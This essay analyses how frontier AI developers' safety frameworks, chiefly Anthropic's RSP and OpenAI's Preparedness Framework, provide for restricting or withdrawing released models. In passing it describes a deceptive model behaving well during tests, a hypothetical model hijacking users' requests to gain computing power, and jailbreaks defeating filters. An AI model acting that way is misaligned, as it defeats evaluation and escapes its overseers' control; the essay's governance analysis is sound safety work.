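# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks provide for withdrawing a released model

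## What it means to take a released model out of use

A frontier AI safety framework is a policy in which a company that builds highly capable AI models publishes the dangerous abilities it tests for and the protections it will apply when a model has them. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published such a policy, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

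The companies wrote these policies by choice, and Anthropic (2026) still described the RSP as voluntary when it issued the third version in February 2026. The law now backs part of them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and OpenAI has issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with that statute and with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A developer that breaks its own published rules may therefore face legal consequences, if the rules are specific enough for a breach to be clear.

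### From threshold to safeguard

The main part of a framework is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its protections. To set one, the developer considers a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, and works out how a model could help cause it and what minimum abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines the threshold as that minimum set of abilities. The developer then tests each new model, and if the results come close to the threshold, it must examine the risk more closely and, usually, add safeguards before going further.

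Safeguards fall into two groups. Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, from theft. Deployment safeguards limit what users can get out of the model. In its online log of changes to the RSP, Anthropic (2026) describes four layers of deployment safeguards that it planned in October 2024. Access rules set who may use the model and on what terms, with looser settings for vetted partners. Classifiers, which are smaller models, screen prompts and answers as they pass. Slower monitoring examines the answers afterwards, and a rapid-response procedure finds and patches jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get round the other protections.

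In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra while it was still unreleased. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can, with little or no human help, find unknown flaws in well-protected systems or plan and carry out a sophisticated attack on them. OpenAI's preliminary tests did not show that Astra could do this, but the results were strong enough that the company could not rule it out. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI responded by pausing all work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. It also confined testing to isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks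 and tools, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model before release.

Astra had no customers at that point, and the frameworks are clearest about models in that situation. METR found nine elements that recur across the twelve policies. One of them, present in nine policies, is a set of conditions for halting deployment plans, but none of the nine elements deals separately with a model that people already use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to "deploy" a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If deploying means only the initial release, the rule stops applying after release day. If it includes every further day of service, the rule also requires the company to withdraw a model as soon as its safeguards prove too weak. A developer can remove the doubt with one explicit sentence about released models,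 such as the one in Anthropic's policy between October 2024 and February 2026.

### What can go wrong after release

The gap matters because tests before release do not catch everything. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives several reasons. Testing methods are still new. Some dangers appear only when a model meets other software, critical infrastructure or a determined attacker, conditions that a laboratory cannot fully reproduce. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until it ends. Some harms also take time to develop.

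Tests at release also can't detect risks that only arise later. People keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model, such as connecting it to tools, writing better prompts, or wrapping it in a program that lets it pursue a goal over many steps. A model that was safely below a threshold at release may therefore cross it a year later, even if its weights haven't changed.

Safeguards can also fail, which removes the reason for thinking a model safe even though the model itself has not changed. In one of the hypothetical cases in *Deployment Corrections*, Company C's filters have stopped misuse for six months when another firm's powerful model leaks. Attackers use the leaked model to write prompts that defeat the filters, and Company C cannot patch the holes fast enough.

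### The measures open to a developer

The developer in such a case has many options between doing nothing and shutting the model down. O'Brien and colleagues call the full range "deployment corrections" and sort them into limits on users, frequency of access, functions and uses, with shutdown as the most extreme measure. The table lists the measures that matter most for the frameworks in rough order of severity.

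| Measure | What the developer does | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter filters and limits | Blocks more prompts and answers, caps the number of requests, or switches off functions such as web browsing | Restrict |
| Vetted users only | Closes the model to everyone outside a list of approved customers | Restrict |
| Rerouting | Sends risky requests to a weaker model and leaves the rest alone | Restrict |
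| Rollback | Replaces the current version with an earlier one | Roll back |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of use for everyone | De-deploy, or withdraw |
| Deletion of weights | Destroys the model itself | Permanent withdrawal |

The order is only rough because severity depends on the user. An ordinary subscriber loses access when a company reserves a model for vetted firms, but may hardly notice a rollback. A company can therefore call a change a restriction when most of its customers experience it as a withdrawal.

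Filters and limits are the easiest step, and the developer can reverse them in minutes. The developer might block answers that look like malware or the genome of a virus, reduce the amount of text the model can take in at once, stop customers from retraining the model for their own purposes, or cap the number of requests. In another invented case, Company A raises its hourly request limit, which makes autonomous agents built on its model practical. When some of these agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country, the company restores the old limit for everyone except a few customers such as emergency services.

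Rerouting is more selective. A classifier screens each request, and those it flags go to a model that lacks the dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues describe a less selective form, in which customers in safety-critical fields keep the new model and the developer moves everyone else back to the previous generation until it fixes the fault.

Each of these steps depends on an assumption. Filters help only as long as users can't get around them, and a list of approved users helps only as long as nobody breaks into their accounts. Company C considers keeping access open for its approved customers but decides against it because their accounts could be compromised. A rollback works only if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues allow for a market removal that includes previous versions. A developer that trusts none of these assumptions is left with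 withdrawing the model. The developer still has the weights, so it can release the model again, but it also has to keep its security safeguards in place because the weights could be stolen. Deleting the weights rules out both re-release and theft, along with any chance to study what went wrong.

A developer can combine these steps. *Deployment Corrections* describes a company reserving the full model for outside auditors while giving the public a version with fewer functions. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats the measures as a spectrum that works only if the developer keeps continuous logs and sets thresholds for acting in advance. Without logs and thresholds, a developer would have to choose a measure during the incident, with little idea of how far the problem had spread.

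Withdrawing a model is harder once many businesses depend on it. Hardly anyone had come to depend on Microsoft's abusive chatbot Tay when the company shut it down after 16 hours, or on Meta's science model Galactica when it was shut down after three days. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies have built into their products breaks those products, sends customers to competitors, and could lead to deaths in some industries. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to grow more reluctant to withdraw models as this dependence deepens, and they fear that cautious companies will lose ground to careless ones. They recommend that developers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts and that customers in critical fields keep a fallback ready.

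The same worry explains why they care who may order a shutdown. They don't recommend a particular division of authority, but their third hypothetical case shows what they have in mind. Overnight, a model begins hijacking other users' requests to gain computing power. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, and by five in the morning the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader follows a written plan for this situation and shuts the model down without further approval. OpenAI's process for release decisions is slower by design. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. That may suit a launch that can wait a week, but whether it suits a model already misbehaving in customers'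 hands depends on what authority the company has delegated beforehand.

Redeployment, the return of a withdrawn model to use, needs its own rule. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. They want outsiders to test it and, in some cases, a ban on its return until an independent review approves it. Their warning about contracts also applies here, since a company that has guaranteed continuous service can come under pressure to bring a model back too early.

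### How far a withdrawal reaches

A developer can withdraw a model only where it still controls access. Removing the model from the developer's own apps and websites is easy. Withdrawing it from the programming interface (API), through which other companies build the model into their products, works in much the same way. These companies send requests to the model without receiving its weights, so the developer can refuse the requests and disable the model in all their products at once.

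Withdrawal is more complicated when a model is also sold through cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which may hold a copy of the weights and run it on their own machines. Whether the developer's decision takes effect there depends on who hosts the copy and what the contract requires. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep a record of every party with access to the weights and to bind each of them to carry out any withdrawal the developer orders.

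A developer cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published. Anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on private hardware, remove its safeguards and pass it on. O'Brien and colleagues leave such models out of their scheme because restrictions on them are largely unenforceable. Stolen weights present the same problem. Most large-scale use of any model runs in cloud companies' data centres, so these companies could in principle find and switch off a big service built on published or stolen weights, but not a copy on somebody's own computer. This matters for Google DeepMind's framework, which accepts the open release of a model's weights where the company judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company could not reverse such a release if it later changed its mind.

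Withdrawing a model also cannot recall what it has already produced. If a user has obtained a pathogen design from the model and circulated it, shutting the model down prevents further such cases but does not take that design out of circulation.

A model withdrawn from customers can still be used inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, sorts the company's safeguards by stage: research, internal deployment to its own staff and systems, and external deployment to customers. Ending only external deployment is acceptable for some dangers, since outsiders can no longer misuse the model. It does much less when the model itself is the source of the danger, as in the case of the hijacked requests.

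Developers also retire old models for commercial reasons, usually with months of notice and a newer model for customers to move to. They withdraw a model for safety reasons when its continued use carries a risk they are unwilling or not permitted to accept, and they can do so without warning or an equivalent replacement.

### When a developer has used a provision

Because companies pull models for so many reasons, a withdrawal proves nothing by itself about a framework. OpenAI once took a tool for detecting machine-written text offline because it was inaccurate, and no capability threshold came into it. A provision counts as invoked only if the developer states publicly that it acted on a model in use because of that provision. Every rollback, restriction or withdrawal then falls into one of these classes:

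- (a) The developer named the provision as its reason.
- (b) The act fits the framework, but the developer did not attribute it to the framework.
- (c) The reason lay elsewhere, for instance in poor quality, in cost or in a legal demand, such as the government order that took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 out of use in June 2026.

The test relies on what developers say, so it probably undercounts the acts that frameworks prompted. A company may follow its framework without mentioning it, and an outsider would then put the act in class (b). But an act's being in class (b) is weak evidence that a framework made any difference. A company that tightens its filters after a jailbreak is doing what its framework calls for, but any sensible firm would do the same without a framework.

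A developer can invoke only a provision that was in force on the day it acted, so the date of a withdrawal matters as much as the reason for it. The frameworks change often. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the ninth version in under three years, took effect in July 2026, and Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. Some of the provisions that would have mattered most were in force for a fairly short time.

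## 2023: the first policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's first RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023, included a procedure for a released model that proves more capable than its tests had shown. OpenAI's first framework followed three months later and had no such procedure, though one of its rules can be read broadly enough to cover the same case. Both companies were thinking mainly of future models. Anthropic stated on the first page that its commitments did not change current uses of Claude, its family of models, beyond the safety practices it already followed.

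The RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic adapted from the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level sets the safeguards required for models that pose a given degree of danger. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable, or add too little to what a search engine offers, to pose a risk of catastrophe. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

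The policy's main promise was to pause training or delay the release of new models whenever Anthropic's safeguards lagged behind its models' abilities. That promise did not cover models already on the market. Anthropic planned to let its partners keep using those models during a pause. The models would already have passed safety evaluations, so the plan makes sense only if those evaluations were right.

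### Anthropic's procedure for a released model

Item 2d of the policy's evaluation rules covers the case in which they were wrong. It applies when Anthropic learns that its testers "under-elicited" a released model, meaning that they failed to bring out its full abilities, and that the model can in fact pass the tests for the next safety level. (Passing is bad news here, since the tests look for dangerous skills.) Anthropic committed itself to these steps:

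1. Stop supplying the model to new customers.
2. Review the existing uses of the model for serious risks that would amount to a "safety emergency".
3. If there is an emergency, work rapidly to add the minimum safeguards needed to go on serving existing customers responsibly.
4. Keep the affected customers informed and support them throughout.
5. After an emergency, find out in detail what went wrong and change the policy to prevent a repeat.

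Existing customers therefore keep the model while Anthropic investigates, and the third step aims to continue service even in an emergency. The only mention of de-deployment is a prediction that it "should not be necessary in the majority of deployment cases". The second step uses "deployment cases" for the existing uses under review, so Anthropic was apparently predicting that most customers could keep the model, while leaving room to cut off a minority whose use was too risky. It did not predict how often it would have to withdraw a whole model.

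Anthropic did not define a safety emergency, set a deadline for the review or say who would decide. Nor did it commit to withdrawing the model if no additional safeguard proved good enough. The preceding item, 2c, sets stricter rules for a model that crosses into the next level during training than Anthropic set for one already released. Anthropic must lock down access to the weights immediately, and stakeholders including the chief executive and the head of information security must meet at once to consider deleting them.

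Anthropic also promised to patch any newly found weakness in an ASL-3 model that could enable catastrophic harm, and suggested doing so within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur. If attackers would need eight weeks to exploit a jailbreak, the suggested deadline would be four weeks. Anthropic also promised to document and test its ability to restrict access to an ASL-3 model in an extreme emergency that it could not otherwise mitigate. This is the closest the policy comes to a shutdown plan, but it does not state when Anthropic must restrict access. The policy also required Anthropic's contracts with distribution partners, such as the cloud companies that resell Claude, to hold them to the same or similar safety measures.

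Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who makes sure the company follows its policy. The officer reports every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body separate from Anthropic's management, and had to report sooner if there was a substantial failure. Both bodies were also to receive test results promptly, and the board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the LTBT. But Anthropic gave neither body a stated part in deciding whether a released model should stay in use.

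### Why Anthropic expected to withdraw little

Anthropic's confidence rested on its safety buffer, a deliberate gap between the point at which a test triggers and the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic measured the gap in effective compute, roughly the computing power that a model of a given ability would have needed if training methods had not improved. It planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer.

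Suppose that a model with an effective compute of 1 unit falls just short of triggering the test. The next test comes at 4 units at the latest. The danger point is at about 6 units, so the second test comes before it and leaves room for effective compute to grow by another half while the evaluators finish their work. By the same reasoning, a released model that turns out to trigger the tests has probably not reached the danger point, and most customers can safely keep using it.

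Anthropic's tests were also cautious. To measure whether a model could act on its own, Anthropic planned to give it tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, such as setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's programming interface to steal customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and it triggered the warning by passing half the tasks. The definition of ASL-3 also covered any improvement that could be made after training for less than 1% of the training cost, so Anthropic might already have allowed for a low-cost improvement discovered later.

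The weakness of item 2d is that it applies only after the measurements have failed. Under-elicitation means that testers underestimated the model, and at first nobody knows by how much. If a new technique improves a model just below the trigger as much as an eightfold increase in effective compute would, the model passes the danger point despite the buffer. Anthropic planned to repeat its tests every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, which would have limited how much could build up unnoticed. But it said it would run these tests during training and fine-tuning, and did not clearly promise to keep testing a model after release.

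In *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published after the UK's AI safety summit of November 2023, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the order of the steps. He argued that a company that discovers such a jump in ability should shut the model down first and hold its meetings afterwards. Customers would be annoyed at getting the previous model for a while. The company would then check whether the emergency was real, which he thought it could often do within hours, and might find that the buffer had held or that the new abilities were harmless. He also doubted the buffer, because it assumes that abilities grow smoothly with computing power.

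His order is safer if the buffer has failed, and a company can't know at the outset whether it has. But customers lose the model for every false alarm, and if Anthropic was right about the buffer, most alarms would be false. Frequent shutdowns could also make a company reluctant to look for problems. Mowshowitz acknowledged a similar difficulty when he discussed another item in the same list, saying that people will try to avoid setting off an alarm if nobody can cancel it. Still, a shutdown of a few hours is a fairly small harm compared with leaving a possibly catastrophic model running during a review with no deadline.

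*Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared the policy with UK government guidance, which asks developers to prepare to "pause training runs or reduce access to deployed models" when their safeguards are not ready. The report, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shares three authors with *Deployment Corrections*. It praised Anthropic for planning its finances around a possible pause and called for other companies to do the same. It also suggested that developers review their service agreements with customers, which could otherwise get in the way of a pause.

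Their main criticism of Anthropic's treatment of released models was that monitoring relied on automated detection alone. They recommended adding human reviewers and, at higher safety levels, something like the round-the-clock security centres that large companies run to defend against hackers. The procedure depends on somebody noticing a problem, because item 2d starts only when it "becomes apparent" that a model is more capable than the tests showed.

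### OpenAI's scores and the rule on deployment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published on 18 December, set out a scorecard for rating each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each area received two scores. For the pre-mitigation score, evaluators tested the model without safeguards, including versions specially trained for the misuse in question. For the post-mitigation score, they repeated the tests with the safeguards in place.

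The framework illustrates the difference between pre-mitigation and post-mitigation scores with an invented scorecard. In it, a model that writes as persuasively as a newspaper opinion piece scores medium for persuasion before mitigation. Safeguards bring its writing down to the level of a low-quality article, so its post-mitigation score is low.

OpenAI then set a rule that only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below "can be deployed". A separate rule allowed further development only of models that scored high or below. If a model reached high in any area before mitigation, OpenAI would not "continue with deployment" until safeguards had brought its score back to medium. Those safeguards could include limiting the model to trusted users.

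A model's pre-mitigation or post-mitigation score could rise after release if users found new abilities or a jailbreak defeated the safeguards. If "deployed" is read broadly to include every further day of service, OpenAI must restrict or withdraw a model once its post-mitigation score reaches "high".

Some of the text supports that reading. OpenAI promised to update the scorecard frequently, using evidence of real-world misuse, which would be odd if the scores stopped mattering once a model was released. It listed "pausing deployment" among the possible responses to a risk. The phrase "continue with deployment" also seems to refer to a service that is already running.

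But OpenAI used almost the same phrase in the framework's first worked example, where the model "has just been trained" and has no users, so continuing with deployment means going ahead with the release. A footnote also defines deployment as the range of ways of "releasing" a technology. In the second worked example, staff discover a much better prompting technique and forecast that a model still in training will reach the critical level for cybersecurity within six months. The technique would presumably also make the models that customers already use more capable, but the example deals only with the one in training.

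The text therefore better supports the narrower reading, under which the rule governs only release. OpenAI could have applied the rule to a model already in use, and a cautious company probably would have, but nobody could have shown that leaving the model running broke its commitment. Even under the broader reading, OpenAI had not specified how quickly it would act or what would happen to existing customers.

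OpenAI's rule allowing release at medium also depended on how closely a score matched the real danger. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz pointed out that no small team of testers can get as much out of a model as the whole internet will after release. He mostly accepted releasing a model that really was at medium, but objected to releasing one merely because it had not reached high in internal tests. OpenAI planned to test at every doubling of effective compute, more often than Anthropic, but did not promise a fixed-size buffer between its tests and its thresholds.

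### Who could act at OpenAI

OpenAI was more specific about who would decide. Its Preparedness team ran the tests, watched for misuse and sent a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the leadership and the board. The SAG weighed the evidence, and its chair sent a recommendation to the leadership (the chief executive or a person he designated), which made the decision. OpenAI stated that the leadership could also decide without the SAG, so the SAG could not block a decision by delaying it. The leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board.

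OpenAI's framework had a fast track for emergencies. If a severe risk developed quickly, for instance because OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety had changed, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to deal with its report urgently, and the SAG's chair would coordinate with the leadership on an immediate response. The fast track could apply to released models as well as new ones. But OpenAI set no deadline for it, and did not authorise the Preparedness team or the SAG to switch a model off by themselves. The overnight shutdown that O'Brien and colleagues imagined, in which a security team acts while the chief executive sleeps, would have needed further delegation of authority.

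OpenAI also planned safety drills at least once a year to practise its default responses to fast-moving emergencies and test whether they held up under business and cultural pressures. A drill could have revealed any inability to shut a model down before a real emergency did. But the SAG was supposed to recommend measures that were as targeted and undisruptive as possible without compromising safety, and to treat a pause in deployment or development as a last resort.

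OpenAI's board could reverse the leadership's decisions and order a different course of action. OpenAI did not limit this power to new releases, so the board could have ordered the withdrawal of a dangerous model that the chief executive had decided to leave in use. Press coverage focused on launches. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that the directors could hold back a model that the leadership considered safe, and noted that the board had recently, and briefly, ousted the chief executive, Sam Altman.

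Mowshowitz welcomed the board's power to overrule because it gave the board an option short of dismissing the chief executive, but he wondered whether the directors would always be well informed and feel free to use it. His larger objection was that the leadership could decide to proceed as easily as to stop. He wanted the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board each to have a veto over risky releases, as well as a "big red button" to halt things in an emergency. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not stop.

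His red button would have helped most with a model already in use. A board is a useful check on a bad decision, but it is slow to stop a model because it has to learn of the problem, meet and overrule the chief executive.

In 2023, Anthropic's policy set out the first steps for a released model but did not state who would decide to withdraw it. OpenAI's framework named the decision-makers but gave them no steps to follow. Anthropic replaced version 1.0 of its policy on 15 October 2024 with one that dealt directly with inadequate safeguards. OpenAI kept its beta framework until it issued a second version in April 2025.

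## October 2024: Anthropic promises to de-deploy if safeguards fall short

Anthropic first promised to withdraw a released model in version 2.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 15 October 2024. If milder measures could not make a model safe enough, Anthropic would "de-deploy the model" and give customers a less capable one, below the threshold that had required stronger safeguards. The promise stayed unchanged in versions 2.1 (March 2025) and 2.2 (May 2025), and Anthropic removed it in February 2026.

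Version 2.0 also redefined AI Safety Levels to describe only safeguards. In 2023 they had described models as well. Every Anthropic model had to meet the ASL-2 Standard, which included training the model to refuse harmful requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic thieves. A model that reached certain capability thresholds had to meet the ASL-3 Standard, which consisted of a Deployment Standard meant to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model and a Security Standard meant to stop most attackers from stealing its weights.

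### Which models the promise covered

The promise applied "in any scenario" where Anthropic determined that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards but Anthropic could not put them in place immediately. That includes released models, since only a model already in use can be de-deployed.

Anthropic also shifted the burden of proof. Under the 2023 procedure, Anthropic had to act once it "becomes apparent" that a released model was more capable than the tests had shown. From version 2.0, it had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds, or else treat the model as having crossed them.

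Anthropic also promised to check both new and existing models "as needed". Version 2.2 called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting. The Responsible Scaling Officer could order one sooner. If Anthropic fully tested and released a model in January, the next full assessment would be due in July. Anthropic should ideally finish it within about a month, so by August it would know whether the model now needed ASL-3 safeguards. But the words "as needed" leave some doubt about whether every older model would be tested.

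The interval had been three months under version 1.0. Anthropic lengthened it because the shorter one had led its teams to favor frequency over quality in testing. In its review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting a model try a task several times and keeping the best answer, but it judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

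Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold safety buffer because Anthropic no longer thought the science of evaluation could support such a precise figure. Without the buffer, Anthropic had a greater need for a plan to withdraw a model from existing customers.

The promise had a narrow trigger, however. In versions 2.1 and 2.2, only one threshold, CBRN-3, required the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. A model reached it if it could give people with basic technical training significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that could do the work of a junior AI researcher at Anthropic needed the ASL-3 Security Standard and a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, but not the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Anthropic listed cyberattacks as an ability to watch but set no threshold for them, so a released model that became expert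 at breaking into computer systems would not have triggered the promise.

The promise also didn't mention safeguards above ASL-3. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a higher weapons threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It expected that threshold to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet defined. It promised to define them before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold, but that doesn't help if a released model is later found to have reached it.

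### Interim measures, then withdrawal

Once a model came under the promise, Anthropic had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. It would usually do this through interim measures, which had to provide the same level of assurance as the ASL-3 Standard but be faster or simpler to put in place. Its examples were blocking some of the model's answers, sending requests in one field to a less capable model, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. To protect the weights, it could move them to a dedicated, isolated network.

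A quick fix can be as safe as the full standard if it is cruder. A carefully trained filter can distinguish a vaccine researcher's question from a bioterrorist's at least some of the time, while a rule that sends every question about viruses to a weaker model stops both. To limit the effect on legitimate users, Anthropic promised in a footnote to choose whichever measure changed customers' experience least, considering only those that met the safety criteria.

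Anthropic promised "stronger restrictions" if no interim measure was good enough, which it called unlikely. It would withdraw the model and give customers one below the capability threshold. For most of them this would probably feel like a rollback, since the obvious replacement is the previous model. But Anthropic could not use that model if it had the same dangerous ability.

Anthropic could release the model again once it could meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a less strict condition than O'Brien and colleagues had wanted. Anthropic required its own report on the safeguards and the approval of its own officers, and said only that it might consult outside experts before deciding.

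If Anthropic could not protect a model's weights well enough, even with interim measures, it would delete them. A model above the CBRN-3 threshold needed both halves of the ASL-3 Standard, so Anthropic could withdraw it temporarily if its filters were inadequate but delete it permanently if its security was. The promise does not mention copies of the weights held by cloud companies. The contracts with those companies may have covered deletion, since Anthropic had to document how its models met the standard on partners' machines and the RSO had to check major contracts against the policy.

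Anthropic added that, because interim protections were available, stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". It had made a similar prediction in 2023, but this time it also committed to withdrawing the model if they were needed.

In other respects, version 2.0 required less of Anthropic. Its sequence of steps omitted version 1.0's requirements to stop supplying the model to new customers at the start and to keep affected customers informed. Mowshowitz's objection to version 1.0, that a company should shut down a suspect model before investigating, also applies to version 2.0, because the model can stay in service while Anthropic works out an interim measure.

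### Who decided

The chief executive and the RSO approved interim measures. They then had to share their plan with the board of directors and the LTBT, but neither body had to agree to it. Anthropic did not say whether the two officers had to share the plan before acting on it. For launches, by contrast, they had to send the board and the LTBT their decision and the evidence "before moving forward".

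Anthropic did not say who would decide that interim measures had failed and that the model had to be withdrawn. The chief executive and the RSO had general power over "any deployment-related issues" arising from the company's reports on abilities and safeguards, so they would almost certainly have made the decision. They also approved launches, so they would have been reviewing their own earlier decision. Jared Kaplan had taken over as RSO from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum copy of the company's announcement.

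The policy contained some checks on the decision-makers. Staff could anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), and Anthropic promised a way to pass complaints about the RSO to a board member. The RSO had to notify the board promptly of any breach that posed a material risk. About once a year, an outside reviewer was to check whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether its judgements had been sound. These checks could expose a decision to keep a dangerous model running, but they probably could not overturn it within days.

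Anthropic also did not say what would happen if neither officer could be reached. An engineer who found a model misbehaving overnight would have needed the company's unpublished procedures to know whether she could switch it off.

### How much the wording left open

Anthropic included a glossary of twelve terms in version 2.2 and set seven criteria for the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, including attacks by expert testers, rapid repair of jailbreaks and rules for trusted users. But it did not define "promptly" or set a deadline for choosing an interim measure or giving up on one that didn't work. In the January example, Anthropic has a target date in August for finishing its tests but none for acting on the result.

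Anthropic defined "acceptable levels" of risk indirectly, by describing the safeguards required at each threshold as those intended to reduce risk to an acceptable level. For a model above the CBRN-3 threshold, whatever risk remains once the ASL-3 Standard is in place is therefore acceptable, so the acceptable level depends on how good the ASL-3 safeguards have to be.

In May 2025, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* adopted a "largely qualitative" reading of the requirement, under which the company had to identify the most likely ways a model could help someone make and use such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in their way. Anthropic rejected a stricter reading, under which safeguards would have to be completely effective. It argued that the RSP provides for monitoring and rapid repair, which makes sense only if some attacks get through. It also argued that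 a policy meant to be proportional could not require "extraordinarily restrictive measures" whose drawbacks were out of proportion to their benefits.

The first argument seems right. No filter stops everything, and if one successful jailbreak counted as a failure, Anthropic would have to withdraw its models repeatedly. The second argument is more troubling for a promise to withdraw, because withdrawal is about the most restrictive measure there is and costs the most when the model is popular. A company that weighs its safety standard against cost may therefore conclude that a popular model still meets the standard after its safeguards have weakened considerably.

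The report suggests when Anthropic might have had to act. It assumed that an attacker without expert training would need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months. Anthropic could often adjust its filters against a new jailbreak in 1 to 10 days, but a jailbreak that exposed a basic weakness might require a new defence that took weeks or months to build. If the attacker needed six weeks, a ten-day repair would stop the attack in time, but a new defence that took two months would come too late. Anthropic would then need an interim measure or, failing that, a withdrawal. Its published response plan includes neither, and lists only the two kinds of repair.

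Anthropic could also change the standard. In version 2.2, which took effect in the same month as the first ASL-3 release, it narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, such as staff with standing access to the systems that handle the weights. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned, plausibly, that the kind of weapons catastrophe it feared would involve large numbers of people with access to an unprotected model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to lead to that than a theft. Still, the change made it easier to keep the promise to delete poorly protected weights, because a model can't fall short of a requirement that the company has removed.

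Such a change needed the approval of the board, which had to consult the LTBT. Another footnote allowed for a larger change. If a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, reasoning that its models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Under that footnote, a model that should have been withdrawn could come to meet the rules without any improvement in its safeguards.

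### Preparing for an emergency

Version 2.0 separately committed Anthropic to prepare for withdrawing a model quickly. Anthropic promised to write internal procedures for several kinds of incident, including a severe jailbreak or other weakness in a deployed model. These procedures were to include "restricting access in safety emergencies that cannot otherwise be mitigated". Anthropic also promised to run exercises. The new promise covered every model in use, whereas a similar one in 2023 had covered only ASL-3 models, which Anthropic did not yet have.

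Anthropic did not promise to publish the procedures or the results of the exercises. Its log of changes to the RSP, which runs to May 2026, has no entry for an exercise in restricting or withdrawing a model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exercises in which hired experts and staff simulated attacks on the company's systems. Those exercises tested whether an intruder could reach the weights, not whether staff could quickly withdraw a model from customers. Anthropic may well have run drills in restricting or withdrawing a model privately.

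### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The Effective Altruism Forum article *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cites a *Time* report that Opus 4 triggered the protections after evaluators found it might help novices build biological weapons.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* presents the decision to apply ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, since the company had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2 but had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. After that launch, Anthropic decided to apply the protections to its next most advanced model whether or not it needed them. The company wanted the safeguards ready before they were required,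 and it expected to learn from running them.

The test results for Opus 4 then supported the precaution. The model did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers told Anthropic that its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and under the RSP's burden of proof, that was enough to require ASL-3 safeguards. The decision was therefore less voluntary than the word "precaution" suggests.

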